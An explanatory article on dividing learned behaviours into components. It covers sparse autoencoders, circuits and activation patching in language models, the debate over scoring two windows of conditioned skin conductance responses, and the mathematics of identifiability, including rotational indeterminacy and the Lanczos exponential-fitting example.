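# Dividing a learned behaviour into internal components, and how to tell whether the data support the division

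## What it means to divide a learned behaviour into components

To decompose a learned behaviour is to divide it, or the signal or network behind it, into components that together account for the behaviour. A learned behaviour is a regular way of responding that a network, an animal or a person acquired through training. A component is an internal part that researchers propose makes its own contribution to the behaviour, such as a group of neurons, a direction in a network's activity, a set of weights or a bodily process. Researchers who study artificial neural networks look for components to explain, predict and edit what the networks do. Psychophysiologists, who record bodily signals such as sweating and brain potentials, have worked on a similar problem for much longer, because several processes often contribute to one recording.

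A behaviour can usually be divided in several ways, and a method designed to find components will nearly always return some. A division is unsupported when the data do not favour it over one with fewer or different components. Much of the current vocabulary for this problem comes from work on neural networks, where an investigator can read every internal number and still not know what produced a response.

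### From input to output

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear rule. A common rule, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero. If a neuron has weights 2 and −1, the inputs 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 = 2, and it outputs 2. The inputs 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 = −2, and it outputs 0. Once training ends, the weights stay the same for every input. The numbers that a particular input produces, such as the 2 and the 0, are called activations. The last layer gives a score, or logit, to each token that could come next, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities.

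Transformers, the networks behind most language models, alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers contain several heads, each of which moves information from some positions in the text to others. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each position separately. Both add their results to a running vector called the residual stream. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a model that is tiny by commercial standards but still has four layers with six heads each, a residual stream of 768 numbers and about 67 million parameters.

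None of these numbers is labelled. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process, but nobody writes the capabilities the network learns from it. Networks can learn surprising methods. One small transformer learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using a Fourier transform, which researchers worked out only afterwards. Some image models identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. When a photograph shows both fish and fingers, a correct answer could be based on either.

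Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps. Decomposition breaks the network into simpler parts. Description supplies a hypothesis about what each part does and how the parts interact. Validation tests how well the hypothesis predicts the network's behaviour, for instance what will happen when someone removes a part, or which inputs will make the network fail. If the predictions fail, the researcher must revise either the description or the decomposition. They regret that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions. This mistake is easy to make because a researcher can write a fluent description of a badly chosen part.

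Some researchers work in the opposite order, starting with a concept or an algorithm and searching the network for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore separate the algorithm (the "what" of an explanation) from its location in the network (the "where").

### Features, circuits and weight components

Neurons, heads and layers are poor units for dividing a learned behaviour, even though engineers built the network out of them. Single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues judge whole layers too coarse. Researchers have therefore proposed other units.

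A feature is a direction in a network's activations that researchers take to represent one property of the input, such as "is written in French". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard model, in which an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions and each weight is the current value of that feature. A space of 768 dimensions has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. If the network represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a reading of one feature is slightly affected by the values of the features it overlaps with. Shi and colleagues call this arrangement superposition.

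The usual tool for recovering features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, the SAE approximates the activation a(x) that an input x produces by

â(x) = h₁(x)d₁ + h₂(x)d₂ + … + hₘ(x)dₘ + b

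Here d₁ to dₘ are the dictionary directions, h₁(x) to hₘ(x) are non-negative numbers that give the strength of each direction on this input, and b is a constant vector. Training pursues two goals. The first is reconstruction: â(x) should lie close to a(x), with the squared difference as the measure of error. The second is sparsity: most of the h values should be zero on any one input. A common way to get this, which *Position* (2025) describes, is to add a penalty proportional to the sum of the h values, so that the SAE minimises

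‖a − â‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

where the researcher picks λ to set the balance between the goals.

Suvorikova and colleagues call each learned pair of a strength and a direction a latent, and keep the word "feature" for the property of the model that a latent may capture. Training always produces latents, but they may not correspond to anything the network uses, because the formula rewards a compact description of activations and contains no term for the network's behaviour. One check is faithfulness, meaning how closely a proposed set of components reproduces the full network's output. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4. The altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

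A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that reproduces most of the network's performance on one task. Méloux and colleagues define it formally as a subgraph containing at least one path from input to output, and measure its error as the fraction of inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree. A common example is the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the right name, here "Mary". Wang and colleagues found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and Zhang and Nanda (2023) re-examined it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The circuit consists of attention heads, some of which detect that "John" occurs twice, while others, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. More than one circuit can have a low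 error, and Méloux and colleagues found many error-free circuits in a single very small network.

Features describe what flows through a network. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares studying them to watching a program's runtime variables without reading its source code, which corresponds to the network's weights. The third kind of component is a piece of those weights. In *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), each such component has a read direction v and a write direction u. It measures how much of the incoming activation lies along v and adds that amount of u to the output. A further value indicates whether the component takes part on the current token. For example, if v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 2), a component given the input (3, 5) reads 3 and adds (0, 6) to the output.

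Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements for such components. They must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter on any one input. Removing any combination of the others, fully or partly, should preserve the output. Each component should also be simple, because otherwise, they note, the entire network could count as one component. Their method, VPD, began with 38,912 small pieces for the model's 24 weight matrices. After training, 9,972 were still in use, and an average of 205 mattered for each token. With only the pieces VPD marked as important left in place, the model did about as well as the original had after 12% of its training, so this decomposition also leaves out a good deal.

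### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether a component matters by intervening on it. Ablation removes the component's contribution by replacing it with zero, its average, or its value on another input. Activation patching copies the component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measures the change in output.

Patching requires three runs of the model. In Zhang and Nanda's example, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in" in the clean run, and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run, it receives "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with the stored value from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", the component carries something that the answer depends on. A researcher can repeat the patched run for every head or layer to find where the effect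 is concentrated.

A convenient measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The share of performance that the patch restores is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, uses the same ratio. Patching can also be done in the other direction. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run shows which are necessary for it. In both directions, patching detects only what differs between the prompts. Both landmarks are in cities, so the experiment can't show how the model determines that the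 answer should be a city. Ablation and patching can also fail in other ways, some of them because the intervention puts the network into states that never occur in normal use.

### One total, many divisions

To divide a behaviour into components is to claim how many there are, which ones they are, where they are and how much each contributes to a given response. Evidence for one of these claims can leave the others open. In a four-layer model, Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of weight components with substantial weight in several attention heads. When they removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in all the heads where it had been strong or moderate. Someone dividing the same network by heads would instead identify the previous-token component as a single head in the second layer, which directs most of its attention to the previous token. The two divisions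 describe the same behaviour but differ on what the component is and where it is located.

Working out how much each component contributes is harder than it looks. Suppose a network's score for some answer is 10 on input A and 14 on input B, and that the components' contributions add up to the score.

| Proposed division | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| One component | 10 | 14 |
| One steady, one rising | 6 + 4 | 6 + 8 |
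| Two rising together | 5 + 5 | 7 + 7 |
| Two opposed | 13 − 3 | 15 − 1 |

Every row fits the data perfectly. More inputs would not help us choose between the rows, because we can pick any values for the first component and define the second as whatever remains. This happens when components overlap, meaning that several contribute to the same measurement and we observe only their combination. Choosing between the rows requires either a further measurement or an assumption that excludes all but one. A decomposition is identifiable when it is the only one that fits the data under the stated assumptions.

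An ablation provides a further measurement. If removing a part leaves scores of 4 and 8, that result supports the second row, provided that the intervention removed only that part. Two processes could still produce the remaining 4 and 8. The row of opposed components illustrates another problem, which Bushnaq and colleagues raise for weights. If two components cancel each other on some input, removing both leaves the output unchanged, although removing either one alone would change it.

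The table also depends on the components adding together. If they multiply instead, so that the response of 10 is 2 × 5, setting either one to zero reduces the response to zero. Each then appears to contribute 10, and the contributions sum to twice the total. In that case, there is no single correct value for each component's contribution, even if we know exactly how the response arose.

### Splitting and merging

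A decomposition can go wrong in opposite directions. Splitting divides one process into several components, and merging combines several processes into one.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives punctuation as an example of splitting. An SAE with a large dictionary may learn separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even if the model uses the general category. The training formula can favour this outcome. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so the correct number of components was two. For every penalty weight up to about 7, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on reconstruction and sparsity combined than the best possible dictionary of two. Makelov and colleagues also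 found that in GPT-2 small, a two-valued property, the position of a name in the sentence, was spread across at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no evident theme.

Splitting one process into fragments can mislead an investigator who wants to remove a behaviour. Ablating the comma latent leaves the response to other punctuation intact, so the investigator may conclude that the process hardly mattered. Changing the behaviour requires finding all the fragments. Splitting also makes prediction harder, because accurate descriptions of ten fragments do not state the rule that would cover an eleventh case.

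But a finer division is not always a mistake. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether splitting is a problem, and Goodfire describes larger SAEs as showing a model at a different resolution. The division is wrong if the broad category functions as a single unit in the network. Only a test of the fragments' separate effects could establish this. Shi and colleagues looked for such a test of the ten scattered latents and found none.

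The sparsity penalty can also cause merging. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a "red triangle" latent that replaces separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Let "red" be the direction (1, 0) and "triangle" the direction (0, 1), so that a red triangle produces the activation (1, 1). Two separate latents reconstruct it exactly with strengths of 1 and 1, for a total sparsity penalty of 2. A single latent of unit length pointing diagonally also reconstructs it exactly, with a strength and penalty of about 1.41. The merged latent therefore incurs a lower penalty wherever the two properties occur together. Merging can also happen because the dictionary is small. When an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, it can reduce its reconstruction error by giving correlated features a shared latent.

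When a decomposition merges two properties into one component, deleting that component to suppress one behaviour also damages the other, and predictions fail on inputs where one property occurs without the other. Shi and colleagues add that networks sometimes merge correlated features themselves, and that a latent that copies such a merger describes the network correctly even though it doesn't match a list of the properties in the data. Whether the merged latent is an error depends on whether the decomposition is supposed to recover the network's own features or the properties in the data.

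Both errors can occur in one dictionary. In absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent activates instead. Chanin and colleagues, whose study Shi and colleagues review, found a latent in the model Gemma-2-2B that activated on words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent tied to that word was active instead. Ablating the "short" latent lowered the score of the correct first letter, relative to the average wrong letter, by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. Monitoring the S latent would therefore miss "short", and deleting the "short" latent would also remove knowledge of the word's spelling. The ablation makes this case convincing, though it concerns one latent in one dictionary.

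A method that avoids splitting one process into several components can still merge unrelated processes into one. VPD requires the output to survive any combination of removals, so splitting brings no advantage, because surplus fragments of a process spoil the reconstruction when they are left switched on. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available weight components from half to four times that of their main run, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In the SAE-like methods they ran for comparison, that number grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. But they saw signs that some of VPD's components served two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the read direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way. They added a penalty on components that are active too often to encourage these merged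 components to separate, but say they are not confident that this is the best choice.

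## Does a conditioned skin response have two components?

Psychophysiologists have argued since the 1960s about splitting and merging the components of a signal much simpler than a network's activations. When people learn that a picture predicts an electric shock, their palms start to sweat when they see it. If the picture stays on the screen long enough, the sweating often comes in two bursts, one soon after the picture appears and the other shortly before the shock is due. Some researchers score the bursts separately because they attribute them to two psychological processes, while others give the whole interval a single score. Separate scores risk splitting one process into two, and a single score risks merging two processes into one.

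### Fear conditioning and skin conductance

Researchers use fear conditioning to study the learning that underlies anxiety disorders. *Fear conditioning depends on the nature of the unconditional stimulus* (Ney, Nichols and Lipp, 2023) describes the standard design. A neutral picture, called the CS+ (CS for conditional stimulus), repeatedly comes just before something unpleasant, usually a shock. After several pairings, the picture produces a bodily response by itself. Another picture, the CS−, never precedes a shock and serves as a control. The usual measure of learning is the differential response, the response to the CS+ minus the response to the CS−.

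Experiments often begin with a habituation phase, in which both pictures appear without shocks until responses to their novelty fade. Shocks then follow the CS+ during acquisition and stop during extinction.

Skin conductance measures how easily a small current passes between two electrodes, usually on the palm. It rises with sweating, which the sympathetic nervous system controls. A recording shows a slowly drifting level with brief responses on top, each rising steeply and declining slowly. A response starts about 1 to 4 seconds after the event that causes it, so when the shock comes soon after the cue, the response to the cue has hardly begun before the shock triggers another. An interval of six seconds or more leaves time for one response to the appearance of the cue and a second before the shock can have any effect.

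The later response often begins while the earlier one is still declining. The electrodes record only the total of the two overlapping responses.

### The scoring rule and its grounds

Prokasy and Ebel divided the conditioned skin response into three components in 1967, and Prokasy and Kumpfer recommended scoring them separately in a 1973 review. Luck and Lipp (2016), in *When orienting and anticipation dissociate*, set out the resulting rule for a six-second cue. A first-interval response starts 1 to 4 seconds after the cue appears, and a second-interval response starts 4 to 7 seconds after it appears. The third component, the response to the shock itself, starts 1 to 4 seconds after the shock. The scorer measures the height, from onset to peak, of the largest response that starts in each window. For an eight-second cue, the second window runs from 4 to 9 seconds. Both second windows extend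 one second past the start of the shock, because a response that begins so soon afterwards cannot be a reaction to it.

The early response is usually thought to reflect mainly orienting, the automatic turning of attention to something new or important, and the late response mainly anticipation of the shock. Jentsch, Wolf and Merz (2020), in *Temporal dynamics of conditioned skin conductance and pupillary responses during fear acquisition and extinction*, predict from this reading that the early response should decline during both acquisition and extinction, because orienting fades with repetition. The late response should grow while the shocks continue and shrink once they stop, as anticipation should. Prokasy and Kumpfer made a weaker claim. According to Luck and Lipp, they thought both responses were sensitive to learning and justified the division on two other grounds.

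One argument for two components was that the two scores were statistically independent, so a person's early response did not help predict the late one. If a single process of varying strength drove both, strong early responses should usually go with strong late ones. But the scoring rule could hide such a link. If each trial produced only one response, starting sometimes just before the 4-second boundary and sometimes just after it, every trial would have a positive score in one window and zero in the other, which would work against a positive correlation. Jentsch and colleagues also cite a later study in which the two scores were positively correlated, but this can't establish a single process, because people who sweat readily may score high in both windows however many processes there are.

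Prokasy and Kumpfer's other reason was that some experimental manipulations affected the two responses differently. This is better evidence because it concerns what causes the responses. Since then, researchers have mostly disputed how often such differences appear and whether they matter.

### The case for a single score

Pineles, Orr and Orr challenged the convention in 2009. They reviewed a selection of experiments that had scored separate windows and found that evidence of conditioning nearly always appeared in both windows. They then rescored a large experiment in which 287 police and firefighter trainees saw coloured circles for eight seconds each, and shocks followed one of the circles. Their alternative to separate windows was the entire-interval response, which is the highest skin conductance at any point between cue and shock, minus the average level during the two seconds before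 the cue.

The three scores led to much the same conclusions about learning. Luck and Lipp report that the early score and the single score had similar effect sizes, and the late score had smaller ones. Differential responses on the single score correlated highly with those on the early score and less robustly with those on the late score. Pineles and colleagues concluded that the data did not support the division and recommended scoring the whole interval.

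A single score also has practical advantages. Separate scoring takes longer, is hard to automate and requires judgement when responses overlap. Its results also depend on exactly where the boundary between the windows is set. *Worrying Affects Associative Fear Learning*, a conditioning study that used the single score, quotes Pineles and colleagues' warning that separate windows may underestimate a response that falls near the boundary or whose peak time varies between trials.

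These results are good evidence that one score is enough for researchers who only want to know whether conditioning occurred, but weaker evidence that only one process exists. During ordinary conditioning, the CS+ becomes both more threatening and more worth attending to, so an orienting process and an anticipation process would both respond more strongly to it than to the CS−. Either account would therefore predict parallel results. The high correlation between the single score and the early score is also unsurprising, because the early response is usually the larger of the two, so its peak will often be the highest point in the interval.

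One result from the same trainees points the other way. During habituation, before any shocks, the early score changed far more than the late score, with effect sizes of .20 and .01, compared with .14 for the single score. We would expect this if novelty mainly drives the early response. But the late response may have been too small at this stage to decline much.

### Telling people that the shocks will stop

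To separate the two accounts, an experiment would have to change orienting and anticipation in different ways. Luck and Lipp argue that instructed extinction does this. After acquisition, the experimenter tells some participants that there will be no more shocks, and their differential response is then usually gone by the first extinction trial.

Experimenters have to interrupt the experiment to tell participants something, and the interruption itself could change the participants' responses. A control group therefore has the same interruption without the information. If the differential response disappears in the informed group, researchers can attribute this to the information only if the response persists in the control group.

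Luck and Lipp tested the single score on data from an experiment they had published in 2015. Its 78 participants saw photographs of men's faces for six seconds each. In acquisition, they saw two faces eight times each, and one face was always followed by a shock to the forearm. The experimenter then came in, said the experiment was half over and checked the electrodes. For the 24 people in the control group, the experimenter removed and reattached the shock electrode and told them nothing about shocks. The experimenter also reattached the electrode for another 30 people, but told them the shocks were over. The experimenter told the remaining 24 the same thing and left the electrode off. Everyone then saw each face eight more times, without shocks. The recording equipment lost one person's data.

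The measure of effect size was partial eta squared, the share of variation that an effect accounts for once the other effects in the analysis are set aside. For the difference between the two faces, it equals F / (F + 74), where F is the statistic from the analysis and 74 reflects the number of people and groups. The single score gave F = 80.61 in acquisition, so partial eta squared was 80.61 / 154.61 = .521.

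| Effect (partial eta squared) | Early score | Late score | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline during habituation | .452 | .025 (not significant) | .415 |
| Difference between the faces in acquisition | .404 | .457 | .521 |
| Group difference in the change across the interruption | .014 (p = .602) | .085 (p = .037) | .012 (p = .645) |

The p values in the last row give the probability of a result at least this strong if the groups did not really differ. The single score had the largest conditioning effect during acquisition, so a researcher with only that evidence would choose it. However, only the late score showed any sign that the instruction had made a difference. On the first extinction trial, control participants still had larger late responses to the face that had predicted shocks (p = .044), while neither instructed group showed a reliable difference (p = .220 with the electrode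 on and .887 with it off).

The early differential response disappeared in every group, but Luck and Lipp think the reasons were opposite in the informed and uninformed groups. In earlier experiments of this kind, people who learned that the shocks were over responded less to the CS+. Uninformed people responded more to the CS−. Luck and Lipp attribute this increase to the interruption, which seems to have made the control group orient strongly to whatever came next, including the safe face. The differential response alone does not show whether the difference disappeared because the larger response fell or because the smaller one rose.

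Suppose, using invented numbers, that on the first extinction trial the control group's responses to the CS+ are 6 early and 4 late, and its responses to the CS− are 6 early and 1 late. The instructed group's responses to both faces are 3 early and 1 late. The early difference between the faces is zero in both groups, while the late difference is 3 in the control group and zero in the instructed group. A single score that counts only the largest response on each trial gives a difference of zero for both groups (6 − 6 and 3 − 3). It misses the control group's late difference because the early response is larger than the late one on every trial.

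In acquisition, the single score may have had an advantage because it can use whichever response is larger on a given trial, so the absence of one response matters less. Some of the large effect may also be an artefact. The trial order made a CS− more likely to come after a CS+ and its shock, when skin conductance had not yet settled. Subtracting this raised starting level would make responses to the CS− look too small and the differential response too large. The subtraction also often gave negative scores, which Luck and Lipp set to zero, affecting 40% of all responses. As a check, they measured the largest response from its own onset instead and say that the results were largely comparable, but they don't report the figures.

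### How strong is the reply?

There is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that the late score captures something the single score misses. The control group's late difference on the first extinction trial only just reached significance, and it came from one presentation of each face per person. The evidence is better over all eight extinction trials, where the late difference between the faces depended on the group (p = .010) and was clear in the control group (p = .004) but absent in the other two. The single score did show a small overall difference between the faces during extinction (p = .039), although Luck and Lipp say it showed none. That difference did not vary reliably with the group, so the single score would still have missed the effect of the instruction.

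Luck and Lipp chose data they already knew showed different patterns in the two windows. The rescoring therefore shows how the single score can fail, but not how often it will. Two other experiments had produced the same pattern, but Lipp was an author of both. Luck and Lipp also analysed each score separately. A group effect that is significant in the late score but not in the single score does not establish that the two effects differ in size. Establishing that would require comparing the scores directly.

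Even a firm result could be explained by a single process. Perhaps the interruption left uninformed participants unsure what would happen next, so any face seemed threatening at first. A few seconds later they would have recognised the safe face and relaxed. One continuing estimate of danger would then produce equal early responses and different late ones. Luck and Lipp's orienting explanation is plausible, but their experiment does not rule this one out.

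Their practical advice does not depend on the answer. They accept that the three scores will usually agree when orienting and anticipation change together. They still recommend scoring separate windows, because researchers can't know in advance when the two will change differently, and a single score may lose that difference.

### Later experiments

If the late response is a purer measure of anticipation, it should follow learning more closely than the early response does. Jentsch and colleagues tested this with longer training than most earlier studies. The 37 people in their skin conductance analysis saw each of two grey shapes 16 times, for eight seconds each time. A shock followed one of the shapes on 10 of its 16 presentations, which made learning slower and easier to track. The early response was measured from 1 to 4.99 seconds and the late response from 5 to 8.5 seconds.

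The two responses changed differently during acquisition, and a direct test of this difference was significant (p < .001). The early differential response was largest in the first four trials with each shape, at 1.33 standard deviations, and fell to 0.59 by the last four. The late differential response was not significant at first, then rose to 0.91 and fell back to 0.66. The evidence for the rise in the late response alone is weaker than reported, because the printed F value of 3.00 corresponds to a p of about .03, not the printed "p < .001".

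The extinction results went against the usual interpretation. The early differential response faded, but the late one was still significant in the last four trials, long after the shocks had stopped. If the late response measures anticipation, people were still expecting shocks at the end. The direct comparison of the two windows was not significant this time (p = .17), so the evidence that they differed comes only from analysing each window separately.

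A much larger data set shows nearly the reverse. Ney, Luck and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning*, combined several of their laboratory's studies, which had used the same six-second cue length and a shock after every CS+. In the extinction data from 402 people, the early differential response shrank but remained significant throughout the eight trials. Among people who had learned with shapes, the late response disappeared after two trials. Among those who had learned with faces, it was significant at the start, absent in the middle and significant again at the end.

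The difference in shock rates might reconcile the two studies. A trial without a shock is a clear sign of change when every CS+ has brought one, but it is less informative when six of the 16 presentations have already passed without a shock, so anticipation could reasonably last longer in that case. This would explain the late responses in both studies while keeping their link to anticipation. It does not explain why the early response faded in the smaller study and persisted in the larger one.

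Ney and colleagues also compared neutral faces with shapes as cues during acquisition, using data from 594 people. They expected the two to give equivalent results, and in the early window they did. In the late window, shapes produced a stronger differential response, but the effect was tiny (partial eta squared = .007). The people compared came from different studies, and the groups were not fully alike. For example, 44 of the 300 people in the shape group failed to report which cue predicted the shock, against 21 of the 294 in the face group. The result is a further sign that the windows can give different results, though it does little to explain why.

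Researchers still use the two-window rule. *The effect of gradual extinction training on the renewal of electrodermal conditional responses* (2024) applied it with a semi-automatic scoring program, which weakens the objection that separate scoring takes too long. The number of windows is one of several choices researchers make when scoring these data. *Navigating the manyverse of skin conductance response quantification approaches* (2022) compared seven approaches that differed in how they defined the baseline and whether they used a mathematical model of the response.

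### Two responses, two measurements or two processes

This dispute involves three claims that need different evidence. The first is that more than one response can occur during a long cue. This claim is well accepted, and anyone can check it by looking for trials on which skin conductance rises, falls and starts to rise again before the shock takes effect.

It is less certain whether researchers can measure the early and late responses separately. No natural boundary divides the two time windows, and laboratories have set it at both 4 and 5 seconds, so the classification of a response that starts at 4.5 seconds depends on the laboratory. Measuring height from onset to peak also understates a late response that begins while an early one is still declining, because the decline cancels part of the rise. *Decomposition of skin conductance data by means of nonnegative deconvolution* (Benedek and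 Kaernbach, 2010) describes an alternative that estimates the overlapping responses from a model of their shape.

Even separate measurements would not establish separate processes. Jentsch and colleagues leave open whether two responses change in size during learning or one response gradually starts later. Averages within time windows may not distinguish these possibilities. Suppose every trial early in training has one response of size 6, starting at 3.5 seconds. Later in training, the same response starts at 4.5 seconds on half the trials. With a boundary at 4 seconds, the average early score falls from 6 to 3 and the average late score rises from 0 to 3. Two separate responses of size 3 on every trial would give the same final averages. A researcher who saw only the averages could report that one component had weakened and another had emerged, when a single response had started later on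 half the trials. The single score would correctly stay at 6 throughout.

Some evidence supports such a shift. Jentsch and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Sjouwerman and Lonsdorf in which responses to both the CS+ and the CS− started later as acquisition went on. That study did not include extinction, so it is unclear whether the delay would persist or reverse once the shocks stopped.

The starting times on individual trials could help show whether there is one response or two. If one response drifts, most trials should contain a single onset that moves gradually later. If there are two, many trials should contain both, and the onsets should stay clustered around two times while the sizes change. Changing the length of the cue would provide a further test. A response that anticipates the shock should move with it once people have learned the new timing, while a response to the cue's appearance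 should stay where it was. Researchers could also change the look of the CS+ and the announced risk of shock separately. If the orienting account is right, the new look should mainly affect the early response and the new risk mainly the late one. For a convincing test, researchers would need to state both predictions in advance and compare the two windows directly.

Success in such a test would support two processes without showing that they are orienting and anticipation. Jentsch and colleagues suggest that people may instead first learn that a cue predicts a shock, which appears in the early response, and only later learn when the shock will come, which appears in the late one. They also cite modelling work by Tzovara and colleagues (2018), in which conditioned skin responses reflected a mixture of the expected outcome and uncertainty about it. The pupil recordings from Jentsch and colleagues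 do not show which account is right. During acquisition, people with a larger late differential response in the skin also tended to have a larger one in the pupil just before the shock (r = .48). The correlation between the early skin and pupil measures was nearly as high (r = .40) but narrowly missed the corrected threshold for significance. Jentsch and colleagues do not report how early skin responses correlated with late pupil responses, or late skin responses with early pupil responses. If those correlations were just as high, the matching pairs would be no evidence for separate processes, since a general tendency to respond strongly could produce them all.

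## The mathematics of when data fix a single decomposition

The disputes over skin conductance depend on experiments for which the rival accounts predict different results. Sometimes a given type of recording cannot distinguish two decompositions, because both predict exactly the same data. Mathematicians can often show this before anyone collects the data, and can work out which extra assumptions would leave only one decomposition.

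### Identifiability and goodness of fit

Let θ stand for a full specification of the components, including their number, form and strengths, and let P(θ) stand for the data, or the probabilities of different data, that the specification predicts. A model is identifiable if

P(θ) = P(θ′) implies θ = θ′

When the data fix a single decomposition, two different specifications never predict the same data. Researchers usually ignore trivial changes, such as swapping the labels of two components or doubling a component's effect on the sensors while halving its strength.

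Goodness of fit measures how closely one specification's predictions match the observed data, not how many other specifications match it equally well. A specification can therefore fit perfectly while infinitely many others fit just as well, as with the four divisions of the scores 10 and 14. Conversely, a straight line may fit curved data badly even though only one line fits best.

The definition compares specifications with each other, so it applies even when nobody knows the true components. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) adapt it to SAEs in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They count an SAE as nearly identifiable if two independent trainings, with unlimited data from the same source, must give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same strengths on each input, apart from order and sign. Agreement between two runs doesn't guarantee that either is right, but they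 consider it a minimum requirement because two runs that give different mechanisms can't both be right.

### The rotation problem

Suppose that several sensors record on several occasions, and put the recordings in a matrix X with a row for each sensor and a column for each occasion. If the components add together, then X = AS. The matrix A holds the effect of each component on each sensor, and S holds the strength of each component on each occasion. Now take any invertible matrix R, meaning one whose effect another matrix, R⁻¹, undoes. Multiplying by R and then by R⁻¹ changes nothing, so

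X = AS = A(RR⁻¹)S = (AR)(R⁻¹S)

For any invertible matrix R, AS = (AR)(R⁻¹S), so the components AR with strengths R⁻¹S fit the data exactly as well as the components A with strengths S. Since there are infinitely many invertible matrices, infinitely many decompositions have the same fit.

Here is an example with two sensors, two occasions and two components. A semicolon separates the rows of each matrix.

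A = [1 1; 1 3], S = [2 2; 1 3], AS = [3 5; 5 11]

The second sensor's reading on the second occasion, for instance, is 1 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 11. With R = [1 −1; 0 1], whose inverse is [1 1; 0 1], the same recordings become

AR = [1 0; 1 2], R⁻¹S = [3 5; 1 3], (AR)(R⁻¹S) = [3 5; 5 11]

In the first division, component 1 has a strength of 2 on both occasions, and only component 2 changes. In the second division, the strength of component 1 rises from 3 to 5. If the first division is correct, a researcher who uses the second will report an effect on a component that did not change. Psychophysiologists call this misallocation of variance and have studied it in simulations.

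More recordings of the same kind don't remove the ambiguity, because each new occasion adds a column to S, and the same R transforms that column along with the others. The ambiguity grows with the number of components, since R contains four freely chosen numbers for two components and 10,000 for a hundred. Factor analysts call it rotational indeterminacy, after the case in which R rotates the components without stretching them.

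### When noise hides the components

A model can be identifiable in theory and still defeat the analyst. Cornelius Lanczos gave a well-known example in his 1956 book *Applied Analysis*, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses it to test curve-fitting software. The curve in NIST's *Lanczos1* is a sum of three processes that decay at different rates:

f(x) = 0.0951e^(−x) + 0.8607e^(−3x) + 1.5576e^(−5x)

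The file gives the value of a sum of three exponentials at 24 points between x = 0 and x = 1.15. Two different sums of three or fewer exponentials can agree at no more than five points, so the exact values at these 24 points determine the three components.

But a sum of only two exponentials comes very close:

g(x) = 0.305e^(−1.58x) + 2.202e^(−4.45x)

| x | Three exponentials | Two exponentials |
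|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.513 | 2.507 |
| 0.2 | 1.123 | 1.127 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.376 |
| 1 | 0.088 | 0.089 |

The curves differ by no more than 0.007 at any of the 24 points. An analyst whose measurements are accurate to about two decimal places would have no reason to prefer three components to two, and would report decay rates of 1.58 and 4.45 when the true rates are 1, 3 and 5.

Even when the number of components is known, small rounding errors in the data can noticeably change the fitted components. When NIST fitted three exponentials to values with 14 digits, the coefficient of the slowest component was 0.0951, the correct value. With six digits, in NIST's *Lanczos2*, the best-fitting value was 0.0963. With five digits, in NIST's *Lanczos3*, it was 0.0868, which is 9% too low, although rounding to five digits changes no data value by more than 0.00005.

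More data help here, unlike in the rotation problem. If each measurement has a random error of about 0.01, averaging 100 recordings reduces the error to about 0.001, small enough to begin to separate the two curves. But averaging does not remove systematic errors, such as a wrong assumption about the shape of the decay.

### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

To escape the rotation problem, an analyst has to assume something about A or S that most choices of R would violate.

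Principal component analysis (PCA) assumes that the component directions are perpendicular and their strengths uncorrelated. It first finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. If all the components differ in variance, the result is unique apart from the sign of each component.

The directions of real processes need not be perpendicular. In the matrix A above, the two components affect the sensors in the proportions (1, 1) and (1, 3), directions only 27 degrees apart. Suppose their strengths vary independently and by equal amounts. PCA then gives a first component in the direction (1, 2.41), which lies between the two real ones and accounts for 97% of the variance. The second component points in the direction (2.41, −1) and resembles neither process. An analyst would probably report a single dominant process,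 even though both processes vary equally.

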